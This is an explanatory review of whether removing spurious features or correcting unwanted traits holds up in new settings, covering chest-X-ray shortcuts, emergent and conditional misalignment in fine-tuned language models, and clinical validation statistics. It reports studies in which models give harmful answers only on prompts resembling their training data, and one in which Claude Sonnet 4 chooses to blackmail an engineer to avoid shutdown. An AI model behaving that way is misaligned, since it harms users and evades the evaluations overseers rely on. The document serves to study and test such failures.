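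### Gains that shrank under equal tuning

Early papers reported that specialized methods like DANN beat ordinary training on new domains, but later comparisons didn't confirm this. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a collection of image datasets that each contain several domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. When they tuned every method under the same rules, no method, including DANN, beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average.

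"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters. Many methods look good if researchers choose the hyperparameters using results from the new domain, but a hospital installing a model usually has no such results.

This problem matters especially for removal, which requires choosing how strongly to remove the feature. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) notes that removal methods are highly sensitive to this choice, and carefully tunes all of them before comparing them on detecting collapsed lungs, with chest drains as the shortcut. A simpler approach that can leave the network unedited gave the best results. It adjusts the predictions for patients with and without a drain as if the disease were equally common in both groups.

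In the earlier two-cue example, this approach would cancel the spurious cue exactly. The classifier adds 2.20 to the log odds when the spurious cue is positive. Because 90% of cases in that group are positive, adjusting the share to 50% subtracts the same 2.20. The correction requires knowing or predicting who has a drain, but so does DANN during training. It is therefore a natural alternative to any removal method that targets a known feature.

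### Predicting the drop without external data

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, tried to estimate a model's performance at a new hospital from source data alone. They randomly shuffled the pixels of each X-ray, which destroys all anatomy and keeps only the mix of light and dark. A doctor can't read such an image. If a model trained on shuffled images still predicts the disease, it must be using something like the scanner's contrast settings. Their estimate subtracts this part of the performance:

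estimated external AUROC = source AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5

A covid-19 model had a source AUROC of 0.99 and a shuffled AUROC of 0.80. Its external AUROC was estimated at about 0.68 and was actually 0.64.

The method was applied to 11 pairs of source and external datasets, covering X-rays, CT scans, heart recordings (ECGs), lung sounds and hospital discharge notes. For the notes, the words and letters were shuffled. In 8 of the 11 pairs, the estimate was closer to the external AUROC than the source AUROC was. Its average error was about 0.05, compared with 0.17 for assuming the source AUROC would hold. The largest error was for ECGs, where the estimate was 0.52 and the external AUROC was 0.70.

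This is less impressive than it looks, because the external results were all between 0.58 and 0.77. Guessing 0.70 for every pair would have given an average error of about 0.06. That guess was chosen with hindsight, but it shows that we can't tell from 11 pairs how well the method distinguishes good models from bad ones.

The models trained on shuffled images provide stronger evidence that these cues don't transfer. Their average AUROC was 0.73 on shuffled source data but 0.52, close to guessing, on shuffled data from elsewhere. Pooling two hospitals' X-rays for training didn't remove the problem, since models trained on shuffled images from both still scored 0.61 or more.

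As a quick first check, a developer could calculate this estimate for a model before and after removing a feature. But the estimate would miss any shortcut that depends on shape rather than brightness. A chest drain appears as a thin line that barely changes an X-ray's mix of light and dark, so the estimate could easily miss both the drain shortcut and the benefit of removing it.

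## Do corrected language models stay corrected in new contexts?

A developer can correct an unwanted trait in a language model and see it disappear on ordinary questions, but users will send many kinds of prompts that nobody tested. In experiments from 2026, some corrected models gave almost no harmful answers to standard questions, but gave them between a fifth and a third of the time when the prompt resembled the training data that had caused the harmful behavior. Those corrections changed the training data or the prompts, not the model's internal features. Researchers have largely not tested whether removing features can hide failures in the same way.

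### Discounting a trait during training

After a language model learns to predict text, developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. If the preferred answers contain more flattery or bold text, the model can learn to produce those too.

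Bhalla and colleagues try to find such traits in the data before training and then discount them. They start from a standard result about the best possible outcome of training on a reward r:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x before training, π* is the probability after training, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. If the reward is a sum of parts, such as correctness, politeness and flattery, each part multiplies an answer's probability by its own factor.

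Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely before training, but one flatters the user and earns 1 more unit of reward for it. With β = 0.5, training makes that answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other. The corrected reward described earlier, r′ = r − λs (where s estimates the strength of the trait), keeps the two answers equally likely if λs is 1 unit higher for the flattering answer. If λs is only 0.5 higher, the flattering answer still becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other.

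Steering, inoculation prompting (asking for the trait in the training prompts) and data filtering aim for the same result. Developers use the steering and prompting only during training. They can filter out single tokens as well as whole examples.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach

To find candidate traits, Bhalla and colleagues ran an SAE on both answers in each pair in Dolci, an open preference dataset. They grouped latents that tended to be active together and looked for groups that were more active in the preferred answers. The search can start from a trait and look for the parts of the data where answers with that trait are preferred, or start from a kind of prompt and look for the traits that are preferred there.

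They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after preference training. The first version's predictions accounted for 90% of the variance in the observed changes in the latents (R² = 0.9), and the second version's accounted for 58%. The second version's groups of prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model much.

These two figures are not out-of-distribution results, because the prompts came from Dolci itself. They also measure changes in SAE latents, which may differ from what a reader would notice in the answers. Results on HarmBench and XSTest, two safety benchmarks built by other researchers, are more informative about new prompts. The search had found pairs that reward complying with unsafe requests, and the model did worse on both benchmarks after preference training.

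### Corrections tested on other prompts

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the corrections on traits they had planted: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict, and bringing up goblins. For 5% of the fine-tuning prompts, they rewrote the answers to show the trait, and for 5% of the preference prompts, they made new preference pairs. After training on this data, half of the answers to OLMES, a suite of capability tests, mentioned goblins.

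The corrections substantially reduced the planted traits on both OLMES and Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Filtering tokens, which resembles the word deletion that rivaled SHIFT, worked less well for traits like cheerfulness that don't depend on particular words. The researchers knew each trait in advance and computed its direction from answers written to display it, so the experiment didn't test whether they could find an unknown trait.

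The second test used formatting habits that models do learn from Dolci: bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables. Bhalla and colleagues corrected one habit at a time and counted all five in the answers to OLMES questions. Correcting the reward and filtering tokens brought the rates closest to their levels before preference training, with little loss of accuracy. But correcting one habit usually also reduced the others. A linear probe for one habit behaved more like a probe for decorated text in general. SAE latents were more specific but reduced the habits less, perhaps because a single latent covers only some uses of bold text.

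The third test measured refusals in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Preference training made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, but also fewer harmless ones. Similarly, when the cutoff of a diagnostic test is raised, fewer sick and fewer healthy people test positive, but the test's ability to tell them apart doesn't change. A good correction should therefore increase refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. The corrected reward did this more consistently than filtering or steering did. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers left it out of the results.

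The corrections were least successful for four behaviors tied to particular kinds of prompt: flattering users who ask about physics, writing questionable fan fiction, recognizing which benchmark a question comes from, and inventing links on sensitive topics. With the best method for each behavior, only the invented links showed a statistically reliable reduction. Filtering fan fiction out of the preference data didn't stop the model from writing questionable fan fiction, and the researchers found far more similar examples in the fine-tuning data.

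| Test | Source of the prompts | Out of distribution? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted and observed changes in latents | Dolci | No |
| Planted traits | OLMES and Alpaca | Yes, but everyday prompts and test questions |
| Formatting | OLMES | Yes, though Dolci contains some benchmark material |
| Refusals | Safety benchmarks such as HarmBench and XSTest | Yes |
| Physics flattery and fan fiction | New prompts modeled on groups of Dolci examples | Only slightly |

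The corrections worked better on the general prompts in the middle rows than on the prompts in the last row, which most resemble the training data that produced the behavior. Corrections may be weakest on prompts close to that data. But these behaviors are also rare in the data and hard to separate from others, which may fully explain the difference.

### Restraining features inside the model

Emergent misalignment is a more dangerous trait and has provided a harder test of whether corrections last in new contexts. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, when they found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

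Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent it by restraining SAE latents during training. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice, which made 40% of its answers to general prompts misaligned. Then they looked for latents with an effect in both directions, so that steering along the latent made the original model misaligned and steering against it made the misaligned model better. They chose 20 and repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty. For a latent that had risen during the first fine-tuning, the penalty is

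λ × max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the latent's activation in the model being trained and z₀ is its activation in the original model. The penalty is zero unless the latent rises above its original level. For latents that had fallen, the signs are reversed.

With a moderate penalty, 21% of answers were misaligned, and a strong penalty reduced this to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalized layer reduced misalignment to 3% without this side effect. The test prompts were separate from those used to choose the latents. Penalizing random latents, or latents chosen only because they had changed a lot, had at most a partial effect.

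The best evidence that the correction carries over comes from fine-tuning on new data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized the same 20 latents while fine-tuning on six other kinds of harmful data, including bad health advice, bad legal advice and vulnerable code. Misalignment fell by 93% on average, and the models still learned the narrow task. The penalty also gave a better trade-off between safety and learning the task than inoculation prompting or steering. This result is stronger than most in this field because they chose the latents on one dataset and tested them on six others.

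However, when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs (passes through the data), misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers didn't stop it. When they searched the same layer again, they found new latents that could control the behavior, and penalizing these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower. The model had apparently learned to produce the same behavior through directions the original penalty didn't cover.

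In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) studied a single direction linked to a misaligned persona in Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives their main results. The percentages are shares of misaligned answers.

| Intervention during fine-tuning | Without it | With it | Same intervention on a random direction |
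| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation, training small additions to the weights | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Ablation, training all weights | 21.4% | 9.8% | No change |
| Steering away from the persona, training all weights | About 24% | About 51% | Lower than without it |

Ablation helped, but steering away from the persona doubled the rate. This is probably because ablation only sets the component along the direction to zero, while steering subtracts a fixed amount and can push it far below zero, so training has to compensate by strengthening the persona. This fits Bhalla and colleagues' account, in which pushing toward a trait during training leaves less of it to learn and pushing away leaves more. The steering result comes from only one such experiment, but it is a good reason not to assume that a method that suppresses a trait in a finished model will also suppress it during training.

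### Clean answers until the prompt looks familiar

All of these experiments measured misalignment mainly on general prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show how a failure can go undetected on such prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message). The system prompt told the model to write its answer inside a Python string. This format resembles the coding data, but the instruction doesn't ask for anything harmful.

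| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, Python format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Mixing ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data seems to have eliminated misaligned answers to standard questions, even when nine in ten examples were insecure code. But the model clearly still gave misaligned answers with the Python format. The format alone doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under the same system prompt.

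The prompt format works like a spurious feature here. In the mixed data, bad behavior comes with code and good behavior comes with conversation, so the format predicts which behavior training will reward. The model can fit both kinds of data by learning to misbehave only when the prompt involves code.

A topic can also cue misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they changed the road trip in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA was the same as before fine-tuning, so that test would not have revealed the problem either.

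Random samples of real use can miss such failures too. Suppose 1% of prompts ask for the Python format. GPT-4o with 20% insecure code would then give misaligned answers to at most

0.99 × 0.4% + 0.01 × 22.3% ≈ 0.6%

of all prompts. A developer who saw only this average would have little reason to suspect that one group of users gets a misaligned answer more than a fifth of the time.

The second correction, further training on ordinary conversations after the insecure code, worked much better. After 10,000 such conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python format, about ten times the rate on standard questions. That is about 10 misaligned answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), compared with about 1. The difference suggests that some of the behavior survived, but the correction removed most of it in both contexts.

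Inoculation prompting, the third correction, had the most erratic results. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on one dataset to answer personal questions as Hitler would whenever the user asked for a particular answer format. In that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. But the rate was close to 100% when the test prompts included the same instruction. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often brought the persona back. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only instructions very close to it brought the persona back.

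Misalignment also depends on which model wrote the training answers. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When testing included the inoculation prompt, 21.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, similar but harmless instructions no longer caused any misaligned answers.

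### Using familiar prompts to test a removal

None of these three corrections removes an internal feature, so the study by Dubiński and colleagues is evidence about how to evaluate a removal, not about whether removal works. The study's warning does apply directly to inoculation prompting, which is also one of the four methods that Bhalla and colleagues compare.

Removal might do better, because if all of a model's misaligned behavior depends on one direction, ablating that direction should stop it on any prompt. But the behavior may depend on different directions in different contexts. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose their latents using 44 general prompts, so they could have missed a latent that matters only when a prompt looks like the training data. Misalignment returned under longer training, which shows that a model can produce the behavior in more than one way.

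No published study appears to have tested a removal by asking ordinary questions in the format of the harmful training data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu come close, testing both general prompts and prompts from the training domain. But giving bad advice was the intended task on the domain prompts, and they wanted the model to keep doing it, so those results can't show whether wider misalignment remains on such prompts.

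The missing test is simple to run. A researcher asks the model the same questions with and without the training format, before and after the removal. Suppose the removal lowers misalignment from 20% to 1% on plain questions, but only from 30% to 25% in the training format. The removal would look successful on plain questions alone, even though most of the misalignment remains in the training format. The researcher should also test the original model, before any harmful training, on the formatted questions, in case the format itself causes bad answers. A model trained on harmless data in the same format is another useful control, and Dubiński and colleagues used one trained on secure code.

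In ordinary post-training, it may be unclear which examples taught the behavior. Bhalla and colleagues' search could help by listing the kinds of prompt for which the data most strongly rewards a trait, which a developer could then turn into test prompts. It also helps to check the results for each question separately, because on some questions Dubiński and colleagues found more misalignment with a moderate share of insecure code than with a high one. Validation needs other settings besides familiar prompts, including prompts from new sources.

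### Training on cases like the test

A correction can also fail in the opposite way, working on cases like those in training but not on others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from choosing harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model chose such actions in 22% of cases on average across three tests.

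They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, which lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice lowered it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. But training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations, so testing only on the dilemmas would have made the problem look almost solved.

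In another dataset, users face an ethical dilemma and the assistant only advises them. Training on 3 million tokens of this data improved test results about as much as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas that looked more like the test. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior in the audit.

The advice data was less similar to the test, but Claude had also rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, the rate on the test was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. The quality of the answers therefore explains much of the success, and the experiment doesn't show how much the difference in setting contributed.

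Before any correction, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often on one of the tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The model's earlier safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, and Kutasov and colleagues think this training failed to cover situations in which the model acts with tools.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar problem at Anthropic in December 2026. Alignment training often generalizes poorly, and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This broad judgment is some evidence because it comes from a researcher with access to the models, but it doesn't measure how often a particular kind of correction fails.

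Other corrections have carried over well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are good evidence that training fixes are not always narrow. But the tests moved away from the training data, so they may miss conditional misalignment, which appears when prompts are more like that data.

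A correction's success may also depend on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values before alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values in new situations, depending on those documents. A correction that generalizes well in one model therefore needs retesting in another, even with the same training data.

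## How should an external validation of a removal claim be designed?

Researchers who claim that removing a feature helps on new data should fix the claim and the edit first, then run the edited and original models on the same cases in several real settings. They should report the gain in each setting and the range of gains to expect in the next one. Medical statisticians have already worked out most of the methods for clinical prediction models. A full test has seven steps:

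1. State the claim, the target settings and the smallest gain that would matter.
2. Freeze the edited model and the analysis plan before anyone sees target data.
3. Choose several real settings and measure how far each differs from the development data.
4. Run the edited model, the original and the other comparison models on the same cases.
5. Use enough cases in each setting to measure the gain precisely.
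6. Pool the gains and report how much they vary.
7. Have an independent team repeat the test.

### Stating the claim

A testable removal claim specifies the patients, the sites, the edit, the measure, the comparison and the smallest gain that counts. For example: "At emergency departments that supplied no training data, ablating these 12 latents raises the c-statistic for untreated collapsed lungs by at least 0.02 over the recalibrated original model." "Removing the chest-drain feature improves generalization" is too vague to test because it leaves out most of these details.

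In their guide to external validation, Riley and colleagues say that the data must represent the population and setting in which people will use the model. Many studies instead use whatever data are convenient. UK Biobank, for example, recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so validating a model on it leaves the model's accuracy for people of other ages uncertain. For the chest-drain claim, a large public dataset of mostly treated patients would be a poor choice, because the claim is about patients who don't have a drain yet.

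Riley and colleagues also recommend checking a dataset against questions from PROBAST, a tool for judging studies of prediction models. One question is whether all predictors are available when the model would be used. An X-ray taken after treatment fails this check because it shows a drain that would not be there at diagnosis. Another is whether the people who determined the outcome did so without knowing the predictors. Radiologists who label a collapsed lung from the same X-ray can see the drain and may treat it as a sign of the disease, which would make the labels favor the original model. Labels from a CT scan taken before treatment would avoid this.

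### Freezing the edit

An external validation applies a model exactly as its developers specified it, without refitting. For an edited network, the specification includes the latents or directions to ablate, the layer, the strength of the ablation, the decision threshold and the value that replaces each activation. If the ablation sets a feature to its average, that average should come from the development data, because using the new hospital's average would adapt the model to that hospital.

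*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), the update of PROBAST, warns about data leakage, where information passes between development and evaluation and makes a model look better than it is. With feature removal, leakage can also occur if the SAE's training text includes the test prompts, or if the person who judges the latents looks at example images from the target hospital.

Researchers can also leak information by choosing the feature after seeing where the original model fails. Suppose the original model does badly at hospital B on patients with pacemakers, so they ablate the pacemaker latents and report an improvement at hospital B. The improvement may be real, but hospital B is now part of the development data. To support a claim about new hospitals, they need to test the ablated model at another hospital whose data they haven't used.

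Collins and colleagues describe how researchers who dislike the result from a random split can split the data again until they get a better one. The temptation to retry may be stronger with ablation, because trying another set of latents often takes only minutes. If researchers publish a dated protocol and a copy of the edited model before testing, readers can check that nothing changed after the test began.

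Recalibration needs data from the target setting, so the protocol should say in advance how many local cases it will use.

### Choosing settings and measuring how much they differ

*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviews 70 guidance papers. Some of these describe a test on later patients from the same place as a weak form of external validation, because little changes except the date. The strongest form tests the model in a different kind of care, such as general practice for a model developed in hospitals. The papers differ on how many validations are enough.

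The label "external" is therefore a poor guide to how demanding a test was. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) proposes measuring how much the development and validation data differ with a "membership model", a classifier that uses a patient's predictors and outcome to predict which dataset the patient belongs to. If its c-statistic is near 0.5, the two groups are nearly indistinguishable, and the test shows only that the result is reproducible. A higher value means that the test is more informative about transportability (how well performance holds in different settings).

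They tried this on a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg, developed on 1,295 primary care patients. The intercept is the calibration intercept, which is negative when predicted risks are too high on average.

| Data | Membership c-statistic | Patients with a clot | Model's c-statistic | Intercept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development | – | 22% | 0.79 | 0 |
| Validation 1 (primary care) | 0.56 | 16% | 0.76 | −0.52 |
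| Validation 2 (primary care) | 0.71 | 13% | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| Validation 3 (secondary care) | 0.68 | 23% | 0.85 | 0.64 |

The first validation used patients much like the original ones, and the model still overestimated their risk. In the other two validations, the model ranked patients better than it had in development because their predicted risks were more spread out.

For X-rays, a membership model would be more informative if it used a short list of variables, such as age, sex, diagnosis, severity, the presence of a drain and the original model's score, instead of the whole images. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognize hospitals was right more than 99.9% of the time, so a membership model given whole X-rays would have a c-statistic near 1 for almost any two hospitals. Debray and colleagues caution that a membership model's result depends strongly on which variables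 it includes.

Researchers testing a removal claim should also measure q, the share of cases in which the spurious cue matches the label, in each setting. Whether removal helps or hurts can depend on q, as the two-cue example showed.

With language models, a setting could be a group of users, a language, a product or a source of prompts. One setting should be prompts that resemble the training data, since corrected models can fail on them. Ten thousand prompts from one benchmark count as a single setting. Debray and colleagues note in their reporting guidance for data from several hospitals or studies that people from the same source tend to resemble each other, and the same is probably true of prompts.

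### Which models should be compared?

Removing the spurious feature is only one possible reason for the edited model to do better than the original. The table lists the models to run on the same cases and the purpose of each.

| Comparison model | What it checks |
| --- | --- |
| Original | Whether the score is high only because the new cases are easy |
| Original, recalibrated | Whether the edit only shifted or rescaled the outputs |
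| Original, with the cue deleted from the input | Whether editing the input works as well as editing the activations |
| Original, with random features of equal size ablated | Whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect |
| Same model retrained on balanced data | Whether better training data would work as well |
| Oracle trained on cases from the target setting | How much improvement was possible |

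The recalibrated original and the random ablations test whether removing this particular feature caused the gain. Deleting the cue from the input and retraining on balanced data test whether the gain required editing the model's internals. If an edit outperforms the recalibrated original and the random ablations but only matches deleting the cue from the input, then removing the cue helps, but there is no evidence that interpretability was needed to remove it.

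A random control set should have the same number of latents as the targeted set, be active about as often, and change the activations by about as much when ablated. A single random set could do well or badly by luck, so researchers should draw many. If the edit were no better than a random one, it would beat all 19 of 19 random sets only one time in 20.

Two of these comparisons aren't always possible. Removing the cue from the input is easy when the cue is a word, but painting over a chest drain in an image may leave marks that the network can detect. Retraining on balanced data requires examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer. When the development data contains none, as in the problem SHIFT was designed for, researchers should state this in the protocol, because the lack of such examples is the best reason to edit the model's internals.

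In the SHIFT experiment, a classifier trained on balanced data could serve as the oracle because the test data came from the same dataset. In an external test, the oracle should learn from labeled cases in the target setting, separate from the test cases. Suppose that at a new hospital the original model is right 74% of the time, the edited model 78% and the oracle 82%. Removal has closed half of the gap between the original model and the oracle. If the oracle also got only 74%, the problem at that hospital would probably be something other than the spurious feature, such as blurry images.

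Every method should get the same amount of tuning, using only development data, and the edited model also needs its own recalibrated version.

### How many cases does each setting need?

For years, researchers sized external validations by a simple rule based on the number of events (patients who have the outcome). Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on repeated samples from a large dataset and recommended at least 100 events, ideally 200 or more. Others apply the same minimum to patients without the outcome, so the smaller class should have 100 to 200 patients.

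In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) replace this rule with a sample-size calculation. The researcher chooses how wide the confidence intervals may be and enters the expected outcome rate, c-statistic and spread of predictions. Their example is a covid-19 model for hospital patients, 43% of whom were expected to deteriorate. Estimating the c-statistic with an interval 0.1 wide takes 347 patients, but estimating the calibration slope with an interval 0.3 wide takes 949, of whom 408 are expected to deteriorate.

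The old rule would have allowed 233 or 466 patients. Even with 466, repeated studies of a perfectly calibrated model would produce calibration curves that differ by 15 to 20 percentage points over most of the range. When a dataset already exists, researchers can reverse the calculation to find how precise its results would be.

These calculations are for a single model's performance, whereas a removal claim concerns the difference between two models. For accuracy, that depends on the cases where only one of them is right. Let b be the share that only the edited model gets right and d the share that only the original gets right. With n cases,

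gain = b − d

standard error = √((b + d − (b − d)²) / n)

Suppose b is 8% and d is 4%, so the gain is 4 points. Measuring it to within 2 points with 95% confidence takes about 1,140 shared cases. If the two models ran on different cases, with accuracies of 80% and 84%, the same precision would take about 5,650 cases in total. With only 100 shared cases, the margin of error would be almost 7 points, so a true gain of 4 points could be measured as a loss.

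The cases that matter most may also be rare. In the New Zealand X-rays that He and colleagues used, only 170 of the 16,041 images without a collapsed lung showed a drain. A random sample of 1,000 such images would contain about 11 with drains, and finding 100 with drains would take about 9,400 images. Researchers can deliberately include more of these cases if they weight them back to their real share when calculating overall results.

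### Testing the removal method at each development site

Researchers with development data from several sites can use internal-external cross-validation to test how well a model transfers between them before using up any new sites. They develop the model on all the sites but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this until each site has been left out once. They then develop the final model on all the data.

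Collins and colleagues give the example of a covid-19 model built from the records of 74,944 people in nine regions of the UK. When each region was left out in turn, the c-statistic stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. This suggests that the model would perform similarly in another UK region, but it is weaker evidence about other countries.

For feature removal, each round has to repeat the whole search, including the choice of layer, latents and ablation strength. If researchers choose the latents once using all the sites and repeat only the test, every test site has already influenced the edit. When people judge the latents, someone who recognizes the chest-drain latent in the first round will still remember it in the second, so different people could judge the latents in each round.

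This procedure tests a method for finding and removing features, rather than a particular edit. If the selected latents differ greatly between rounds, the method is unstable, and the final edit may depend heavily on chance.

### Pooling results: 12 studies of blood clots

*Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance* (Snell, Hua and colleagues, 2016) used internal-external cross-validation on 12 studies of patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. The studies had 153 to 1,768 patients each and 10,002 in total, 19% of whom had a clot. The model's only predictors were sex, recent surgery or bed rest, and a swollen calf.

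They combined the 12 results with a random-effects meta-analysis. This assumes that the model's true performance differs between settings, with an average μ and a standard deviation τ. The observed results vary more than the true ones, because each study also has sampling error. The 95% prediction interval for a new setting is

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the estimated average, and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer settings. A confidence interval for the average leaves out τ², so it shrinks toward zero width as researchers add settings. A prediction interval doesn't shrink to zero width, because real differences between settings remain no matter how many settings researchers study.

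Snell and colleagues compared three ways of setting the model's intercept in a new population: using the average intercept from the other studies, using the intercept from the study with the most similar share of patients with clots, or estimating a new intercept from local patients. The table gives the average result for each, with the prediction interval in brackets.

| Measure | Average intercept | Intercept of a similar study | Local intercept |
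| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c-statistic | 0.69 (0.64 to 0.73) | 0.69 (0.64 to 0.73) | 0.69 (0.64 to 0.73) |
| Calibration slope | 0.98 (0.59 to 1.38) | 0.98 (0.58 to 1.38) | 0.98 (0.60 to 1.35) |
| Expected-to-observed ratio | 1.02 (0.41 to 2.54) | 0.97 (0.62 to 1.53) | 1.09 (1.05 to 1.14) |

With the average intercept, the model could predict anything from 59% too few clots in a new population to 154% too many. (The similar interval mentioned earlier, from Riley and colleagues, comes from Debray and colleagues' analysis of nearly the same patients.) A local intercept removed most of this uncertainty but made the model predict slightly too many clots nearly everywhere. Snell and colleagues estimated that intercept from the same patients they tested it on, so the result is somewhat optimistic.

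They also calculated the probability that a model would perform well in a new population, which they defined as having a c-statistic of at least 0.7 and a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1. The probability was only 3% for the clot model, even with a local intercept. For a model of breast cancer deaths, tested in eight countries, it was 67% with local recalibration and 22% without. A removal study could report this probability for both the edited model and the recalibrated original.

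### A worked example with six settings

Suppose researchers ablate a feature and measure the change in accuracy in six new settings, with enough cases that sampling error is negligible. The gains are +8, +5, +3, −1, +6 and +3 points. Their mean is 4, and their variance is 9.6, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.1. With six settings, t is 2.57. The 95% confidence interval for the average gain is

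4 ± 2.57 × √(9.6 / 6) = 0.7 to 7.3

and the 95% prediction interval for the gain in a new setting is

4 ± 2.57 × √(9.6 + 9.6 / 6) = −4.6 to 12.6

The results therefore support the claim that removal helps on average in settings like these. They don't support the claim that it will help in the next one. Under the same assumptions, there is about a one in seven chance that it will do harm there. (Snell and colleagues use a slightly larger t, which gives an interval of −5.3 to 13.3.)

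Testing more settings would make the average more precise, but it might never make the prediction interval exclude zero. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same over hundreds of settings, the interval would still run from about −2 to 10, and removal would do harm in about one setting in ten. The developers would have to find out why the gains vary.

Small tests can make the gains look more consistent than they are. Suppose each of the six gains had a standard error of 3 points. Sampling error alone would then explain nearly all of the spread, and the estimate of τ² would fall from 9.6 to 0.6. The prediction interval would narrow to 0.2 to 7.8 points, so the noisier data would seem to support a stronger claim. But six noisy results can't show whether the settings barely differ or differ a lot. Even if the gains were measured perfectly, the true standard deviation across settings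 could be anywhere between about 1.9 and 7.6 points, because there are only six settings.

The calculation also assumes that the tested settings are a fair sample of the settings where people will use the model, and that the true gains are normally distributed. Public medical datasets often come from large research hospitals, so a prediction interval based on them may not apply to a small rural clinic.

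### Explaining why the gains vary

Differences in q could account for all the variation in this example. If removal loses L points on cases where the cue matches the label and gains G points on the others, then

gain = G − q(G + L)

With the values from the SHIFT experiment without retraining (L = 6.8 and G = 60), a gain of 8 points corresponds to a q of 78%, and a loss of 1 point to a q of 91%. A modest difference in the share of people who fit the stereotype can therefore make a useful edit harmful.

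If q explains the variation, someone in a new setting can measure q there instead of relying on the wide prediction interval. With about 300 labeled biographies, they could estimate q to within 4 points, and therefore the gain to within about 3 points. This works only if L and G are similar across settings, which the validation can check by comparing the formula's predicted gain with the observed gain in each setting.

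The protocol should name q in advance as a possible explanation, because with only a few settings it is easy to find a variable that fits. In the breast cancer example, Snell and colleagues noticed that one country had the worst calibration slope. Leaving that country out raised the probability of good performance without recalibration from 22% to 32%. They had a plausible reason for excluding it, a different pattern of risk over time, but they chose it after seeing the results. The 32% also doesn't apply to a new country that might resemble the excluded one.

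### Independent tests and reporting

Binuya and colleagues found broad support for having independent researchers carry out external validations. One reason may be that, as mentioned earlier, models scored higher when their developers took part. The independent team should choose at least some of the settings itself, since developers can pick favorable ones without meaning to. The team also needs the edited model, the SAE and the code.

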